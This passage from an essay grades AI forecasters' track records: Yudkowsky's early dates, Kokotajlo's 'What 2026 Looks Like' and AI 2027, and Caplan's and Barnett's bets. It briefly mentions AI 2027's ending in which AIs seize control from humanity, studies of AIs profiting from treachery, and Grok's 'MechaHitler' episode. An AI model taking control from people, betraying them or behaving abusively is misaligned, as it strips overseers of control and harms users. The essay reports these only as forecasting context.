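Predictions about how quickly AI would pass through the range of human ability are harder to score. Yudkowsky held that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between the idiot and a chimpanzee, which suggests that an AI wouldn't stay mediocre for long. Christiano thought in 2022 that this view was faring poorly, because AIs were spending years at mediocre levels in one field after another. AI has since progressed faster in mathematics. Fourteen months after the first olympiad gold medals, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Whether that vindicates Yudkowsky depends on when one starts counting, because language models had been poor at mathematics for years before they won gold.

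The most extreme claim is still unresolved. When Hanson pressed him, Yudkowsky suggested that economic output could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week, once an AI had developed the right nanotechnology. Todd finds no large effect of AI on GDP so far, but the jump Yudkowsky described would begin only after an AI had become far more capable than today's.

Christiano concluded that neither man had clearly won, but that Yudkowsky's view had held up better overall. Davis, who had supplied the best evidence for Yudkowsky, warned that explaining afterwards why your view left you "less surprised" by events isn't much harder than rationalizing the view in the first place.

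### Early dates and abandoned methods

Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, wrote the list of failures that Jotto999 shared. He worried that newcomers were deferring too much to Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom. He called his own examples cherry-picked and thought there was around a 50% chance he would want to correct something.

In an essay he last updated in 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet would arrive "no later than 2010." He thought someone would almost certainly misuse it, and hoped superintelligence would come first. In 2001 he apparently expected his own small institute to build an AI that would surpass human intelligence by 2020 at the latest, and most likely in 2008 or 2010. Both forecasts were clearly wrong, though we can't measure exactly how badly he did because he gave no probabilities.

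The charge that Yudkowsky thought neural networks were a poor route to AI takes more judgment to assess. His early technical work assumed that people would design a mind and write its code. The institute worked on Flare, a programming language meant to help build such an AI, and promoted it as able to solve problems that no other language realistically could. By 2005 he was planning to build AGI with a few brilliant people and a successor to his own theory of general intelligence. Garfinkel admits he had only skimmed or not properly read much of this work, but knows of no promising later research that builds on it.

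Choosing one route doesn't mean predicting that another will fail, though Yudkowsky has since acknowledged that deep learning scaled and generalized much faster and earlier than the view he argued to Hanson implied. Christiano says that inside OpenAI he gave more than a 25% chance that language models would improve with scale as much as they did, and he is confident that Yudkowsky's probability was lower. He may well be right, but Yudkowsky never published a number to compare.

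Garfinkel's other examples mostly depend on whether the reader agrees with him. One is that Yudkowsky put the probability of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s, when, in Garfinkel's view, Yudkowsky's arguments still had large gaps. No one can check that forecast against events until there is a superintelligence.

Yudkowsky was about twenty in 1999, and he has disowned everything he wrote before 2003. Garfinkel thinks Yudkowsky's opinion from 1999 still matters because it so closely resembles his present view that an emerging technology will soon kill everyone unless a few people prevent it. Garfinkel adds that when Yudkowsky wrote about his early mistakes, he mainly regretted overlooking the alignment problem, rather than being overconfident about dates. One alignment researcher replied that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, since people who never make large claims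 have nothing to get wrong. That is a good reason to read Yudkowsky's arguments but a much weaker reason to adopt his probability, because someone can be excellent at noticing which questions matter and still be too sure of the answers.

His early failures also make his present refusal to name dates look better in one respect. He twice predicted when world-changing technology would arrive and was wrong both times. If he stopped giving dates because of that experience, he learned something sensible, although he remains confident about the outcome.

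### A pessimist who writes down the details

Kokotajlo shows that expecting doom doesn't prevent someone from forecasting the years before it. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", an essay that described each year from 2022 to 2026. He started from the technology of the day, guessed what the next year would bring, and based each later year on the one before it.

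Spicer (2025), in *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far*, picked out 35 predictions about the first three years and graded them.

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

Just over half of Kokotajlo's predictions were right, which is impressive for a story he presented as only one way things might go. But the predictions varied widely in difficulty. One was simply that hype would build in 2022, while another was that the largest training run by 2024 would use around 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which was roughly correct. Spicer graded them in about an hour, mostly by intuition. The share of correct predictions fell from 78% in 2022 to 44% in 2024, as one would expect when each year's predictions build on the previous year's.

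In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through Kokotajlo's whole essay with him. Kokotajlo had foreseen that text predictors would become chatbots, that chatbots would later write notes to themselves before answering, and that several AIs would then work together as agents, and he got the timing roughly right. He had also expected AI assistants to take off in 2026. He was too early about new chip factories, and he expected developers to train agents on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, coding and web research. His biggest miss was predicting so much AI propaganda and censorship that American liberals and conservatives would be using separate sets of technology by 2026.

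Kokotajlo told Collier that he was probably wrong about this, but that the effect might be exactly as large as he had predicted without anyone noticing. Commenting on Spicer's grades, he conceded that his Mormon-led internet hadn't appeared, then joked that Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter might mean things were "basically on track lol." Jotto999 accused Yudkowsky of using the same ways to soften a failed prediction. They do little harm here, because the original text is specific enough for readers to grade it themselves, whatever Kokotajlo says about it.

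### How AI 2027 is doing

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described a much faster sequence, in which AI automates coding in early 2027, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence within the year. In one of its two endings, AIs take control from humanity. Kokotajlo and colleagues later noted that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later, so by their own estimates events were always more likely than not to run behind the scenario.

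| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| A score of 85% on a standard coding benchmark by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI-like company earns $18 billion a year by late 2025 | About $20 billion |
| The same company is worth $500 billion by June 2025 | Reached by October |
| Largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| China merges its AI projects by mid-2026 | It doesn't seem to have done so |
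| Leading company is secure against major criminal groups and insiders by mid-2026 | Not yet, in the authors' view |

AI Futures Project converted the numerical predictions in *AI 2027* into a pace, where 100% means that events are keeping up with the scenario. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gave an overall figure of roughly 65% for 2025. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put it at 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. They said their biggest error was in predicting public attention to AI. An outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that predictions for August 2025 came true in September.

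Since the forecasters graded themselves, the choice of average matters. In the first grading, averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%. But seven of the fifteen were about computing power, so AI Futures Project averaged by category instead, which gave a lower figure. It also lowered its estimates of how much AI was speeding up research, because it had come to believe its starting figure was too high.

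The group has also changed its forecasts in both directions. Its dates for automated coding moved later during 2025. Kokotajlo's median then moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). These changes are close to the unpredictable movement that Yudkowsky recommends and accuses Metaculus of lacking.

Collier found the accuracy of the 2021 essay unsettling because it made her take the second half of AI 2027 more seriously. Kokotajlo thought she should give the scenario more credence, though not without limit. He pointed out that AI 2027 extends fewer years ahead than the essay did but involves more technological changes, including an unprecedented intelligence explosion.

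His record supports his estimates of doom only indirectly, because it is evidence about when powerful AI will arrive. Suppose the record leads an observer to raise their probability of powerful AI by 2035 from 20% to 60%. If they think powerful AI would have a 90% chance of causing doom, their probability of doom by that route rises from 18% to 54%. If they think that chance is 5%, their probability of doom rises from 1% to 3%. Both figures triple, but the pessimistic one is still eighteen times the optimistic one. The heads of AI companies also expect powerful AI soon, and most of them don't expect it to kill everyone.

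Kokotajlo has made a few predictions about alignment. In 2021 he expected researchers to contrive situations in which an AI could profit from treachery, get confusing results, and argue about them, and he and Collier agree that this happened. AI 2027 predicted that in late 2025 no chatbot would misbehave in ordinary use as badly as Microsoft's had in 2023. AI Futures Project lists Grok's "MechaHitler" episode as a possible counterexample, but isn't sure how far users had provoked it. An optimist could have made either prediction, so an observer can't learn much from them about which side is right.

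### Optimists and sceptics who were wrong

Other people misjudged AI as well as the pessimists. Todd compared forecasts from the previous eighteen months with what had happened by October 2026 and found that nearly all of them had predicted progress that was too slow. Superforecasters and the public did worst, experts did somewhat better, and only company leaders mostly predicted progress that was too fast. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% in September.

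Forecasts were furthest off on long-standing open problems in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median respondent didn't expect AI to solve one, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress of this kind in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy." Fourteen months later, OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is one of the Millennium Prize problems.

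Caplan's miss is especially well documented because he bet on it. ChatGPT had earned a D on his autumn 2022 midterm in labor economics. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan reasoned that at least 95% of new technologies overpromise and underdeliver, and bet Barnett that no AI would get A's on five of his six most recent exams by the end of January 2029. Three months later GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the same midterm, an A and what would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan reported the result, "to my surprise and no small dismay," in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. He at first suspected that the model had seen his answers, but it also got an A on a new midterm the following autumn, as he reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*.

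Two A's don't meet the bet's terms, and there seems to be no public report that Caplan has conceded or paid. Barnett was careful not to declare victory in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. But Caplan clearly expected much slower AI progress, and his winning streak doesn't reflect this yet because it counts only settled bets.

Barnett has also underestimated the pace of AI progress. According to the Manifold market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, he and Besiroglu offered to bet at even odds that no more than one of several AI milestones would arrive by the start of 2026. One milestone was a score above 90% on a test of competition mathematics. In a comment on the market, he said his timelines "were simply too long," and that he hadn't noticed that existing trends already implied he would lose.

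This weakens one argument against the pessimists, that people who warn about AI have repeatedly raised false alarms about its abilities. But it doesn't show that optimists are wrong about doom, since Barnett expected slow progress, changed his mind, and still thinks doom is unlikely.

### Telling principled reluctance from evasion

Someone who declines to forecast for good reasons should behave differently from someone who is avoiding a test. The first should say beforehand which questions their theory doesn't cover, and not claim credit afterwards when events on those questions go their way. They should also hold opponents to no higher standard than themselves, and be able to name an observation that would make them less confident.

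Steven Byrnes mostly meets this standard. In his exchange with Christiano about AI revenue, he said at the start what his view of AGI didn't cover, but when Christiano pressed him, he worked out an expectation that could be checked. If language models replace skilled people before anyone finds the new approach he thinks AGI needs, others will be able to see that he was wrong.

Yudkowsky's record is mixed. He says openly that he can't predict when AGI will arrive or what will happen on the way, so his silence about dates looks principled. He has also made public bets against Caplan and Christiano, and he won the olympiad bet, which had clear terms and numbers but was only one forecast. His claims to foresight don't look principled, because he takes credit for a loosely worded debate and a tweet about Metaculus, and criticizes people whose forecasts are public while his own mostly aren't. He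 told Christiano to earn a reputation through five-year predictions, but mostly hasn't made such predictions himself. He has said that AlphaZero changed his mind considerably, so his views do respond to evidence, but he has rarely said in advance what would make him think alignment was easier.

One reader defended that silence by arguing that a safety advocate can only lose by naming dates, since critics will use a failed prediction to discredit the cause and a correct one means everyone is dead. This incentive to stay silent is real, but an advocate with a weak model would have it too, so it can't show that a silent advocate's model is good. Kokotajlo has the same incentive and publishes dates anyway.

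Optimists face the same questions. Caplan named a test of AI's abilities, reported that the result went against him and said that when the answers change, he changes his mind. His own 95% figure implies that he started with at most a 5% chance that AI would be the exception. If an A within three months was ten times as likely for an exceptional technology as for an ordinary one, a 5% chance should have risen to about a third. Yet when he announced his bet with Colbourn in 2026, Caplan still scoffed at extinction ("Bah!") while acknowledging that AI had developed much faster than most people expected. These positions are consistent if his doubts about doom never depended on AI being overhyped. If they did, he should give readers a higher probability of doom than he had in 2017 or another reason for keeping the old one.
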